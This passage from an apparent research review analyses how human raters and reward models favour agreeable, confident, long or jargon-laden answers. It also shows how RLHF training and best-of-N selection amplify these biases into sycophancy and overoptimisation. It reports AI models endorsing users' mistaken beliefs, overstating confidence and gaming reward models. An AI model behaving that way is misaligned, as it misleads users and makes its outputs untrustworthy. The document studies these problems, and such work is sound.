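The invalid moral claims are harder to reconcile with this reading. Chatbot Arena's margin on them is +23.4, which fits the simple story and is larger than its margin on valid factual claims. Community Alignment's margin is −2.3, so its annotators slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. The team suggests that the difference comes from who the raters are and what they are asked to do. Arena visitors pick a personal favourite, whereas Community Alignment may encourage annotators to think explicitly about values. The exact size of the +23.4 margin is uncertain,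 because the team gives no margin of error for it and included any category with more than 100 comparisons.

Community Alignment's low margins also call for some caution. Three of the audit's researchers helped to create that dataset. Among its annotators in the United States, the margin on invalid factual claims was +10.1, but this rests on only 375 pairs from about 125 choices, each among four answers. If the grader's errors are random, they pull every margin in the table towards zero.

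Sharma's team and Meta's both analysed the HH-RLHF dataset, and they differ more about what the preference for agreeable answers means than about its size. In the Meta figures, the more agreeable answer won 59% of the time, excluding ties. Sharma and colleagues found 56% with other features held equal. The Meta team did not adjust for other features, so some of its margin may reflect qualities that happen to accompany agreement. However, it showed that much of the preference is for agreeing with users who are right.

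### How a reasonable preference can mislead a model

A well-founded preference can still do harm if the reward model can't tell when it applies. Suppose a dataset has 100 comparisons between an answer that agrees with the user and one that disagrees. The user is right in 80 of them, and raters choose agreement in 72. The user is wrong in the other 20, and raters choose agreement in only 6. These raters are behaving well. But a reward model that can't distinguish true claims from false ones learns only that agreement won 78 times out of 100, which gives it an advantage of

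$$\ln\frac{0.78}{0.22} = 1.27$$

in score. It will then prefer agreement with a mistaken user, even though the raters chose the correction in 70% of those cases. Real reward models can recognise many falsehoods, so the danger is greatest for claims that are difficult to check. Bhattacharjee and colleagues make the same point about datasets with many valid claims: raters may reward agreement for the right reason while the model learns a broader link between agreement and reward.

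Training can also amplify a small preference. If agreeableness alone explained the 59% in HH-RLHF, strong optimisation would in theory make a much larger majority of the model's answers agreeable.

It isn't certain that either effect occurs in practice. The Meta team audited the labels without training a model on them, and Sharma and colleagues got mixed results when they examined Claude 2. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 began to give more biased feedback and to repeat users' mistakes more often. But when the researchers used the same reward model for best-of-N sampling on another model, the selected responses repeated users' mistakes less often and were less likely to adopt a user's suggested answer. Claude 2 was also sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so pretraining and supervised fine-tuning probably contributed.

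### Why raters might lean this way

Checking an answer takes time, and raters have an incentive to work quickly. Hosking and colleagues cite earlier research on crowdworkers who look for shortcuts, and expect such raters to judge an answer's fluency before its facts. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's public site for comparing answers, warns that some visitors may vote without reading both answers carefully, or may judge by length, tone or formatting. The paper lists this as a possible bias but does not measure it.

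Raters' first impressions may then affect their other judgements. In one check, Hosking and colleagues showed raters an answer that a model had written for a different request. The raters correctly called it irrelevant, but they also rated it as less factual, although their instructions were to judge facts independently of the request. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) cites earlier work which found that people's judgements of whether an answer is correct agree almost perfectly with their judgements of its overall quality. Raters may value correctness highly, or, as Hosking and colleagues' result suggests, they may assume that an answer they like is correct.

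Comparing what people say they value with how they rate answers supports the idea that perception matters. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed ratings from 1,396 people who had first stated how much they cared about various qualities in an AI's answers. Factual, informative answers scored 88.7 out of 100 for importance, just behind helpfulness. Yet length, formatting and refusal language, which the survey had not mentioned, were at least as closely linked to the ratings as text measures of the stated qualities. The text measures were crude, and people did favour models that others perceived as strong on the qualities they cared about. But an answer can seem factual without being so, and Hosking's experiment suggests that a confident tone helps create that impression.

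Even a patient rater can't correct a mistake they share. Someone who believes that Georgia grows more peaches than any other US state (California does) will judge an answer that repeats this to be accurate and a correction to be wrong, even when trying to reward truth. Collecting more ratings from people with the same belief won't help. This fits the decline in Sharma's results on harder misconceptions, if Claude 2's uncertainty is a fair guide to what people find plausible.

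Some raters may have no settled view to report. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examines cases in which annotators gave inconsistent judgements. The annotators seemed to have no real preference about generic content such as greetings, and to form one on the spot about value-laden content. Tone or an agreeable opening could plausibly influence a preference formed this way. The analysis covers only inconsistent judgements and relies on the researchers' interpretation of the content, so it doesn't show how common either case is.

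People may also reward courtesy more than agreement. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) rewrote online comments about personal conflicts to sound more receptive toward the asker, while keeping the original verdict and reasons. Participants rated the rewritten comments about 1.5 points higher on a seven-point scale, and the gain was at least as large when the comment told the asker they were in the wrong. An assistant could therefore win approval by disagreeing kindly, but a reward model may not learn to separate warmth from agreement if the two usually occur together in its training data.

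Finally, it may matter whether the rater also wrote the prompt. *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025) quotes OpenAI co-founder John Schulman's conjecture that sycophancy "probably results when you have the same person doing the prompting and labeling". Schulman calls the question important and understudied. The idea is plausible, since only the person who asked has a belief or self-image to protect. Cheng and colleagues, cited by the Meta team, found that users preferred and trusted sycophantic advice about their own relationships.

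The Meta figures only partly support the conjecture. Arena visitors, who vote on answers to their own prompts, favoured agreement with invalid moral claims far more than the HH-RLHF crowdworkers, who were playing a user. Across all claims, however, the crowdworkers favoured agreement slightly more. The two datasets also differ in their prompts, models and instructions, so neither comparison isolates the effect of judging answers to one's own prompt. A direct test would be to have the person who wrote a prompt and a stranger choose between the same two answers. If prompt writers chose agreement more often, the thumbs-up clicks that OpenAI added to its training signals in April 2025 would be a riskier source of feedback than contractors' ratings, because the clicks come from the person who wrote the prompt.

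## What do reward models favour besides correct answers?

Reward models tend to give higher scores to answers that sound certain or agree with the user, even when the answer is wrong. Many also respond to length, jargon and vague wording in ways that people don't. These biases appear even in models that score very well on the main reward model benchmarks.

Researchers find a bias by taking an answer $y$, changing one feature to get $y'$, and comparing the two scores:

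$$\Delta = r(x, y') - r(x, y).$$

If the content stays the same, the difference in score comes from the feature. Comparing answers that differ naturally doesn't isolate the feature.

Most audits report how often $\Delta$ is above zero, which doesn't show how large the effect is. A reward model that adds 0.01 points for a confident tone and one that adds 5 points would both favour confident answers every time. Tests that set a feature against correctness give more information about size, because the answer with the feature scores higher only if the feature adds more reward than correctness does. All these results also describe only the fixed set of answers used in the test (the audit distribution), and a model under training may write different kinds of answers.

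### Stated confidence

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested whether reward models favour stated confidence. They added one line to answers from *RewardBench* (2024), a benchmark in which each prompt comes with a better ("chosen") and a worse ("rejected") answer. The line gave a confidence rating out of 10, picked at random from 7 to 10 for high confidence or from 0 to 3 for low. The prompt explained the scale.

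Leng and colleagues found that when two copies of the same answer differed only in their stated confidence rating, reward models consistently scored the more confident copy higher. That is reasonable for a chosen answer, but the models did the same for rejected answers, where low confidence would be more fitting. Without ratings, the models mostly picked the chosen answers over the rejected ones. When the chosen answers were given low ratings and the rejected answers high ones, the models picked the rejected answers far more often.

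Every reward model in the study favoured answers with high confidence ratings, though the strength of this bias varied and it was weaker without the instruction about ratings. Preference datasets seldom contain confidence ratings, so the models probably didn't learn the bias from examples of them. They may have generalised from the confident wording that raters tend to favour. The test is also somewhat artificial, since few answers in ordinary use end with a confidence rating.

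To see whether the bias reaches the models that developers train, Leng and colleagues compared two language models before and after preference training. One was trained with PPO and the other with direct preference optimisation. The models' confidence ratings were spread across the scale before training, but most were near the top afterwards.

A more controlled experiment used PPO to train Llama3-8B on 20,480 prompts, some of which asked for a confidence rating. One version used an ordinary reward model. Another used the same prompts with a corrected reward model, which the researchers had fine-tuned to favour high ratings on chosen answers and low ratings on rejected ones. They measured calibration in two ways. Expected calibration error sorts answers into groups by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

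$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{accuracy}_b - \mathrm{confidence}_b\big|,$$

where $n_b$ of the $n$ answers fall in group $b$. The other measure, AUC, is the chance that a right answer has a higher rating than a wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 means the ratings are uninformative. These are the results on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions:

| | Before RLHF | Ordinary reward model | Corrected reward model |
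|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 71.8% | 77.5% | 77.1% |
| Calibration error (points) | 20.8 | 22.2 | 12.1 |
| AUC | 0.589 | 0.511 | 0.557 |

With the ordinary reward model, AUC fell towards chance on all six question sets when the language model answered without first writing out its reasoning. The corrected reward model gave a lower calibration error on all six. Since the two versions differed only in the reward, this is good evidence that a reward model's bias can make a language model overconfident.

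The evidence is weaker for training without prompts for confidence ratings. Leng and colleagues say that plain PPO also worsened calibration, but in their results for Llama3-8B the calibration error fell in 9 of 12 comparisons. Much of this drop came from better accuracy. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, accuracy rose from 54.8% to 73.9% when the model reasoned step by step, and calibration error fell from 43.7 to 25.7 points. A model that always reports complete confidence has a calibration error equal to its error rate, which was 26.1% here, so the trained model was still reporting near-complete confidence in almost every answer.

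Leng and colleagues also tried adjusting the reward model's scores during training without changing the reward model itself. Their method removes the confidence rating from an answer, scores the rest, and rewards high confidence only if that score is above the recent average. This improved calibration too, but stronger adjustments slightly lowered the trained model's results on two tests of general conversation and problem-solving.

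### Hedging, agreement and length

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) audited five reward models using questions with known answers. Three are from Skywork, one is from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI), and the fifth is an older model that OpenAssistant released in 2023, built on the DeBERTa network. Skywork-Llama-8B led the leaderboard of RewardBench 2 (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a harder successor to RewardBench.

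The hedging test compares the same answer introduced by "The answer is" and by "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". In the agreement test, the user's message suggests an answer. The length test compares a wrong maths solution with a short correct one and a long correct one. The table gives Fein and colleagues' results and the RewardBench 2 scores they measured.

| | DeBERTa | Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | AllenAI-Llama-8B | Skywork-Qwen-8B | Skywork-Llama-8B |
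|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 score | 26.4 | 69.8 | 79.8 | 85.4 | 89.4 |
| Accuracy lost when the right answer is hedged (points) | 9.4 | 30.6 | 22.6 | 23.1 | 27.1 |
| Agrees when the user is wrong | 63.3% | 43.1% | 58.3% | 23.7% | 30.8% |
| Agrees when the user is right | 60.2% | 84.0% | 99.6% | 95.9% | 89.3% |
| Scores a short correct solution above a wrong one | 49.5% | 79.3% | 81.2% | 84.9% | 75.2% |
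| Scores a long correct solution above a wrong one | 83.7% | 67.5% | 56.2% | 71.0% | 67.7% |

A wrong answer is less harmful when it comes with a warning, so a good reward model should score the hedged version higher. All five models usually scored it lower. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the hedged version of a wrong answer higher only 2.4% of the time. The one exception was AllenAI's model on the PlausibleQA set, where it scored the hedged version higher 62.6% of the time.

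Hedging the right answer lowered the reward models' accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average. Skywork-Llama-8B scored a hedged right answer above a flatly stated wrong one on only 46.3% of MMLU questions, so hedging often lowered an answer's score more than being right raised it. The DeBERTa model's accuracy fell the least, but it had little room to fall because it was already close to chance.

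On MMLU, Skywork-Llama-8B's preference for unhedged answers had almost nothing to do with how well it could judge the question. Fein and colleagues split the questions by whether the reward model ranked the unhedged answers correctly. It favoured the unhedged version of the right answer 99.7% of the time when its ranking was correct and 98.6% when it was wrong. This is evidence against the possible defence that reward models penalise hedges only on questions they can judge, where the answer is clear and a hedge is unhelpful.

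Reward models handled explicit labels of "low", "medium" or "high" confidence somewhat better. The label that Skywork-Llama-8B favoured correlated at 0.35 with whether it had identified the right answer. For the DeBERTa model, the correlation was practically zero.

For the agreement test, Fein and colleagues kept only questions that a reward model got right when the user made no suggestion. Ideally, the model would agree with every correct user and no mistaken one. The lowest rate of agreement with mistaken users was 23.7%, so even in the best case a bare suggestion changed the outcome on nearly a quarter of the questions. AllenAI's model agreed with almost every correct user but also with most mistaken ones. The DeBERTa model agreed with correct and mistaken users about equally often.

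These answers contained no argument for the user's view, unlike the sycophantic answers in Sharma and colleagues' test of the Claude 2 reward model, which were written to persuade. The rates also depend heavily on the subject. AllenAI's model favoured answers that agreed with mistaken users on 75.6% of maths questions but only 26.5% of PlausibleQA questions.

The length test shows that a bias can change direction from one reward model to another. The short correct solutions averaged 171 words, the wrong ones 184 and the long correct ones 477. The DeBERTa model could not tell short correct solutions from wrong ones, but it picked the correct solution 83.7% of the time when that solution was long. The four newer models were less accurate when the correct solution was long, and the accuracy of AllenAI's model fell from 81.2% to 56.2%, though few readers would choose a wrong solution to avoid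 a padded one. The developers of these four models had curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues think this may have gone too far.

### Reward models compared with people

Many requests have no single right answer, so it makes sense to compare a reward model's preferences with people's. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* did this for four reward models trained on an earlier Skywork dataset.

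Rewriting an answer to add flattery or jargon can change other things about it too. To limit this problem, the researchers had a language model add the feature to each answer, then rewrite the result to remove the feature. They compared the two rewritten versions, so that both would contain the side effects of rewriting. They did this for 100 queries per feature, and three people judged each pair.

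| Feature added | Reward models chose the version with it | People chose the version with it |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% |
| Vagueness | about 61% | much less often |
| Lists and headings | 89.5% | about as often |
| Flattery | slightly less often than people | about 50% |

Reward models strongly preferred structured answers, but people liked them about as much, so this preference isn't necessarily a fault. The reward models were nearly neutral on jargon, choosing it in 47.5% of pairs, while people rejected it in about four pairs out of five. Reward models and people disagreed on more than half of the jargon pairs. Two judges choosing independently at these rates would disagree on 49%, so the reward models were no better than chance at predicting people's choices about jargon.

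The reward models chose flattering answers nearly as often as people did, but they disagreed with the majority of human judges on 40.6% of individual pairs. An audit that compared only how often each chose flattery would have found little wrong.

The training data suggest how a reward model could come to tolerate jargon that people dislike. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons from the Skywork data, the answer with jargon won 54.4% of the time when only one answer had any. But when two answers differed only in jargon, people chose the one with jargon just 20.9% of the time. In ordinary answers, technical terms often accompany expertise, so a reward model can learn to treat the terms themselves as a sign of quality. Across all five features, the average correlation between having more of a feature and being chosen was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for reward models.

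These samples are small, but sampling error of about 5 points can't explain the 26-point gaps for length and jargon. The result for vagueness is less certain because the three judges were the researchers. All the queries were single messages in English, so the study doesn't show how reward models respond to flattery over a longer conversation.

The reward models in this study usually favoured longer answers, while Fein's newer models, tested on different tasks, penalised long maths solutions. Across all of RewardBench 2, Fein's newer models also tended to score longer answers higher, although some of those answers may have been better. The effect of length therefore varies with the task as well as the model, so a fixed penalty for every extra word could correct a bias towards long answers in some cases but worsen a bias against them in others.

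### Which biases a simple correction removes

A reward model represents each answer internally as a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. Fein and colleagues looked for the direction that separates answers with a feature from those without it, and removed that direction before the reward model scored the answer. This linear correction works only if the feature lies mostly along one direction.

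Hedging fits this description well. The correction reduced the average loss of accuracy from 22.6 points to about zero. The correction also worked for length in most of the models. The AllenAI model's accuracy on long correct solutions rose from 56.2% to 75.5%, with almost no change on short ones.

The correction had mixed results for position bias, the tendency to favour an answer because of its place in a list of options. When the researchers moved the correct answer among options A to D on maths questions, the DeBERTa model's accuracy varied with a standard deviation of 27.7 points. The correction cut this to 4.3 but left Skywork-Llama-8B's standard deviation unchanged at 7.6.

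Sycophancy was hard to correct because removing harmful agreement also removed useful agreement. On BigBench, a varied collection of reasoning tasks, the correction reduced Skywork-Qwen-8B's agreement with mistaken users from 36.5% to 16.0%. But on questions the model would otherwise have got wrong, its rate of accepting correct suggestions also fell, from 57.0% to 16.8%. For AllenAI's model on maths questions, useful agreement fell from 96.3% to 27.6%, while agreement with mistaken users rose from 75.6% to 88.7%.

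Agreement with a correct user and agreement with a mistaken one look much the same inside these five reward models. A simple classifier separated them with an AUC of 0.49 to 0.77, compared with at least 0.81 in every model for separating hedged from flat answers. This makes sense, because hedging shows in the wording, while whether an answer should agree depends on whether the user is right. The result rules out an easy repair for these models, but other repairs may still be possible.

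The correction also can't easily remove a preference for the style of particular language models. All five reward models gave somewhat higher scores to text especially typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations between 0.18 and 0.37. This evidence is weaker than that from the other tests because the researchers compared answers that differed naturally, so the Qwen-like answers may have been better.

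Audits of this kind also find only the biases that someone thinks to look for. For example, a reward at OpenAI turned out to encourage metaphors about creatures, which few people would have checked for.

### What RewardBench 2 measures

RewardBench 2 measures how well a reward model picks out a correct answer from worse ones. Malik and colleagues assembled 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished messages from real users. The prompts cover factual accuracy, precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u", maths, safety and staying on topic. In these areas, the reward model scores four answers to each prompt and passes if the one correct answer scores highest, so random guessing would pass about 25% of the time.

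A sixth area, Ties, contains questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one and give the right answers similar scores. The overall score is the average across the six areas. Skywork-Llama-8B has the highest published score, 84.1. On average, models score about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench.

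A reward model can score well on RewardBench 2 and still have a large bias, because most of the test checks only whether the correct answer gets the highest reward. Suppose a reward model adds 1.5 points for a correct answer and subtracts 2 for hedging. If all four answers to a question sound equally sure, it always picks the correct one. It fails only when the correct answer is hedged and a wrong one isn't, and RewardBench 2 isn't designed to create such cases. The benchmark also doesn't compare the same question with and without a user's mistaken suggestion.

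Fein and colleagues' corrections provide direct evidence of this blind spot. Removing the hedging bias left the average RewardBench 2 score of the five models at 70.1%, exactly where it had been. Removing the length bias changed it from 70.1% to 69.3%. If these biases had caused many errors on the benchmark, correcting them should have raised the score. (Their scores for the newer models that also appear in Malik's published results are 5 to 7 points higher than the published ones, so the before-and-after comparison is more informative than the exact levels.)

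Malik and colleagues also checked whether the benchmark predicts how useful a reward model is in practice. Across 113 reward models, its scores had a correlation of 0.87 with results from best-of-16 sampling, but they predicted the results of PPO training much less well. Reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good language models, and some top scorers did badly when they were built on a different base model from the one being trained. They conclude that accuracy on such a benchmark is necessary for good RLHF but "not sufficient". *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models on the original RewardBench, higher scores correlated with worse results after RLHF.

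Malik and colleagues judged the practical usefulness of reward models mainly by benchmarks of skills such as maths, coding and factual recall. A reward model can therefore score well on RewardBench 2 and help a language model do well on those benchmarks, while still favouring answers that are falsely confident or that agree with a mistaken user.

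## Why does training turn a small bias into a large one?

Training enlarges a bias because it multiplies the odds of high-scoring answers instead of matching the share of raters who prefer them. If 60% of raters prefer an answer that endorses a user's mistake, and training favours high scores strongly enough, the model will endorse the mistake almost every time.

This follows from the exact solution to the RLHF objective, written here with its scaling constant $Z$:

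$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{start}}}\big[e^{\beta r(x,y)}\big].$$

Training multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is the answer's reward and $\beta$ sets how strongly training favors high reward, then divides by $Z$ so that the probabilities sum to one. If one answer scores $d$ points more than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's is multiplied by $e^{\beta d}$. This factor grows exponentially with $\beta$, so even a small difference in reward can change the ratio greatly when $\beta$ is large.

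### A worked example

Suppose the starting model endorses a user's false belief 30% of the time and corrects it the other 70%. If raters prefer endorsement by 60–40, every endorsing answer scores 0.405 more than a correcting one. Since $e^{0.405} = 1.5$, training multiplies the odds of endorsement, initially 3 to 7, by $1.5^{\beta}$.

| Optimisation strength β | Odds multiplied by | Share of answers that endorse the belief |
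|---|---|---|
| 0 (starting model) | 1 | 30% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 39% |
| 5 | 7.6 | 76% |
| 10 | 58 | 96% |

The raters' preferences and the reward model are the same in every row. The penalty for moving away from the starting model does little to prevent the change, because the model only has to shift between two kinds of answer it already gives. At β = 10 the KL divergence is about 1.0, roughly the same as from picking the best of six answers.

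The example is simplified. Real answers also differ in clarity, length and tone, and an answer that corrects the user may be preferred for those qualities. Real training stops before it reaches the exact optimum, and what the model learns on one prompt affects its answers to others. The values of β also depend on the scale of the rewards. The percentages therefore show how amplification works but don't predict how sycophantic a particular model will become.

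### The condition for amplification

Shapira and colleagues worked out when this happens for rewards of any shape. Let $g(x,y)$ be 1 if an answer endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. Their main theorem gives the change in the rate of endorsement:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^{*}}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{start}}}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{start}}}\big(g,\, e^{\beta r}\big)}{Z}.$$

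The covariance is positive when endorsing answers tend to have larger weights $e^{\beta r}$ than the starting model's other answers. Sycophancy then rises, and if the covariance is negative it falls. When $g$ can only be 0 or 1, the formula becomes

$$\text{change} = \frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z},$$

where $p$ is the starting rate of endorsement, $m_1$ is the average weight of endorsing answers and $m_0$ that of correcting ones. In the worked example at β = 1, this is $0.3 \times 0.7 \times (1.5 - 1)/1.15 = 0.09$, which takes the rate from 30% to 39%.

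When optimization is weak ($\beta$ is small), $e^{\beta r}$ is close to $1 + \beta r$, so the condition depends only on mean rewards. Sycophancy rises if endorsing answers have a higher mean reward than correcting answers. Shapira and colleagues call this difference the mean reward gap.

They then trace this gap to the raters. Comparisons between two correcting answers may teach the reward model about clarity or length, but only comparisons between an endorsing answer and a correcting one can create a reward gap between the two groups. For each such pair, the probability $P$ that a rater prefers the endorsing answer can be converted to log-odds, $\ln\frac{P}{1-P}$. If human preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model and the data are unlimited, the average of these log-odds equals the mean reward gap. A 60% preference for the endorsing answer in every pair gives a gap of 0.405, as before.

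Human preferences don't fit the model exactly, so Shapira and colleagues also prove a version of their result that allows for error. If all the probabilities lie between 10% and 90%, each percentage point of average error in the reward model's predicted preferences can lower the reward gap by at most 0.11. A bias of 0.405 is therefore guaranteed to produce a reward for endorsement if the average error is 3 points, but not if it is 4. They also give an example of four answers with contradictory preferences, where the raters' bias is positive but the fitted reward gap is negative.

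### When the bias does not grow

The factor $p(1-p)$ is close to zero when the starting model almost always corrects the user. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model confident in its own knowledge shows practically no amplification. This is true when optimization is moderate, but strong optimization can overcome the model's confidence. With the same reward gap of 0.405, a model that initially endorses the belief 1% of the time does so 1.5% of the time after training at β = 1, 7% at β = 5 and 37% at β = 10.

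Amplification can also fail when raters strongly dislike a few endorsing answers. Suppose raters choose the endorsing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where the endorsement is dangerous or absurd. They still choose endorsement in 54% of all comparisons. But the average of the log-odds is

$$0.9 \times 0.405 + 0.1 \times (-4.595) = -0.095,$$

so a very weak push makes the model slightly less sycophantic. Shapira and colleagues prove that such cases exist however often raters prefer endorsement on average, as long as they don't always prefer it.

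This protection disappears quickly as training gets stronger, because the model can drop the endorsements that raters hate and keep the others. In this example, a model that starts at 30% endorsement reaches 37% at β = 1 and 75% at β = 5, which is almost as high as it would be without the strong penalties.

A few answers with very high scores can reverse the direction of change. Suppose all correcting answers score 1, while 90% of endorsing answers score 0 and the other 10% score 3. Correction has the higher average, so at β = 0.5 endorsement falls from 30% to 26%. At β = 2 the high-scoring endorsements dominate and the rate rises to 71%. A developer who tested the model only after light training would conclude that training was reducing sycophancy. (Shapira and colleagues give the mirror image of this case, in which rare, excellent corrections rescue a model that light training has made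 worse.)

### The same effect in best-of-N

Best-of-N sampling keeps the highest-scoring of N answers, so only the order of the scores matters, and a reward gap of 0.001 has the same effect as a gap of 5. If every answer that endorses a mistake scores higher than every answer that corrects it, the developer gets a correction only when all N answers are corrections. If the model originally endorses the mistake 30% of the time, the rate after selection is $1 - 0.7^N$, or 76% for best-of-4 and 96% for best-of-9.

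In the general case, let $U(y)$ be the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than $y$. Shapira and colleagues show that best-of-N changes the rate of endorsement by

$$N\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{start}}}\big(g,\, U^{N-1}\big).$$

The power $N-1$ gives nearly all the weight to the highest-ranked answers. With N = 16, an answer that beats 90% of the others has a weight of 0.21, while one that beats half of them has a weight of 0.00003. Sycophancy therefore rises if endorsing answers are especially common among the highest scorers, even if most endorsing answers score poorly.

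### Tests with real reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested how often the condition holds, using factual questions with a user's mistaken belief or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" added. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers under an instruction to support the user and 64 under an instruction to be accurate. They scored all 128 with public reward models of roughly 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, each trained on human comparisons.

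The supportive answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. The share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged the model's first answer.

Shapira and colleagues then tested whether this tilt predicts how behaviour changes. They applied best-of-N to a different language model and tracked the two groups of prompts separately. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward tilted towards agreement and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. They measured the tilt on one model's answers and the change in behaviour on another's, so the prediction isn't circular. A PPO-trained version of the second model was also more sycophantic than the version before reinforcement learning, though this is a single pair of models.

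The 30% to 40% figure is less certain than the direction of the change. The two instructions may have produced different styles as well as different verdicts, and the researchers didn't control for length or warmth. If the supportive answers sounded more confident, some of their extra reward may have come from tone. The reward models were also small by commercial standards.

On the other 60% to 70% of prompts, correction earned a higher reward, so the theory predicts that training should make the model less sycophantic there. The overall effect depends on the mix of prompts and the size of each gap. This may help explain why Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2's reward model increased some forms of sycophancy and reduced others.

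### Goodhart's law and the first measurements

A rising reward can mislead a developer, for example when it reflects a growing bias. The general principle is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that statistical patterns tend to break down once someone relies on them for control. Lambert traces the popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", to Keith Hoskin in 1996.

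Lambert distinguishes the resulting overoptimisation from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and worse on new examples of the same task. An overoptimised model gets higher rewards, including on new prompts, but those rewards no longer track what users want.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reported the first careful measurement of this effect. Human labels were too expensive for the many measurements the researchers needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold standard" in place of people. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, which they used to train and check proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

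The gold score rose at first, peaked and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, two formulas fitted the gold score well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(a_1 - b_1 d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a_2 - b_2 \ln d).$$

In both formulas, $a$ sets how fast quality rises at first and $b$ sets how strongly overoptimisation reduces it. The constants differ between the two methods and between reward models. In the best-of-N formula, quality peaks at $d = a_1/2b_1$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. In the reinforcement-learning formula, it does so at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results for N up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000.

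With larger proxy reward models, the gold score peaked higher and then declined more gradually. Training the reward models on more comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A larger language model started with a higher gold score and gained less from training, but its score peaked at almost the same distance from the initial model as a smaller one's did.

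In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty made training settle earlier, much like stopping the run early, but it didn't improve the gold score at a given distance from the starting model. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

### Why quality eventually falls

Random error in the reward model can't explain the decline on its own. Suppose the proxy score equals true quality plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution. Among answers with a given proxy score, the expected quality rises with that score at a rate of

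$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}.$$

If quality and noise vary equally, each extra point of proxy reward brings half a point of quality. Quality rises more slowly than the reward, but it never falls.

Gao and colleagues think the decline comes mainly from answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were better throughout that data, the reward model learns to favour length. Training then produces answers longer than any the reward model has seen, and the extra length doesn't make them better.

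Gao's experiment leaves out any bias in human labels, because it treats the gold model's scores as correct. If the gold model favored flattery, a model that became more flattering would appear to improve. The fall in Gao's curves measures the difference between a reward model and the gold model that labelled its data. Shapira's theorems also apply when the reward model copies its raters perfectly, so a developer could stop training at the peak of Gao's curves and still have amplified a bias the raters share.

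### What later research confirmed and revised

The rise and fall also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao's reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods such as direct preference optimisation when GPT-4's judgements are used as the gold standard. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve.

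*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern with rubric rewards. The researchers trained an open 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions, using one language model as the judge. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge graded the model's answers to a separate benchmark. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46%. A constant bias in either judge couldn't make one score fall while the other rose, but errors that changed during training could.

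The square-root scale in Gao's formulas now has a theoretical explanation. When quality follows a normal distribution, the best of N random draws is above average by roughly $\sqrt{2\ln N}$ standard deviations, and the KL divergence of best-of-N is about $\ln N$. Gains should therefore grow with the square root of the divergence. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that the average gain in quality cannot exceed

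$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of quality, $K$ is the KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

Because of the second term in the braces, preference data supports only a limited amount of optimisation. Once $K$ passes $\ln(1 + 2pM)$, further optimisation can't raise the ceiling, and more data raises it very slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 increases $\sqrt{\ln M}$ by only 40%. In experiments by Aouad and colleagues with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, peak quality followed this square-root-of-logarithm curve closely. For the smallest proxy, the curve had an $R^2$ of 0.992, though a plain logarithm fitted almost as well (0.990). The experiments selected and reweighted existing answers without training a language model, and they used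 no human labels.

Collecting fresh preferences during training can delay the peak. Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing a run into $k$ rounds, each with a new reward model, adds $b_2\, d \ln k$ to the final gold score. Going from one round to two therefore helps as much as going from two to four. Their calculation assumes that each new reward model behaves like the first, which they did not test.

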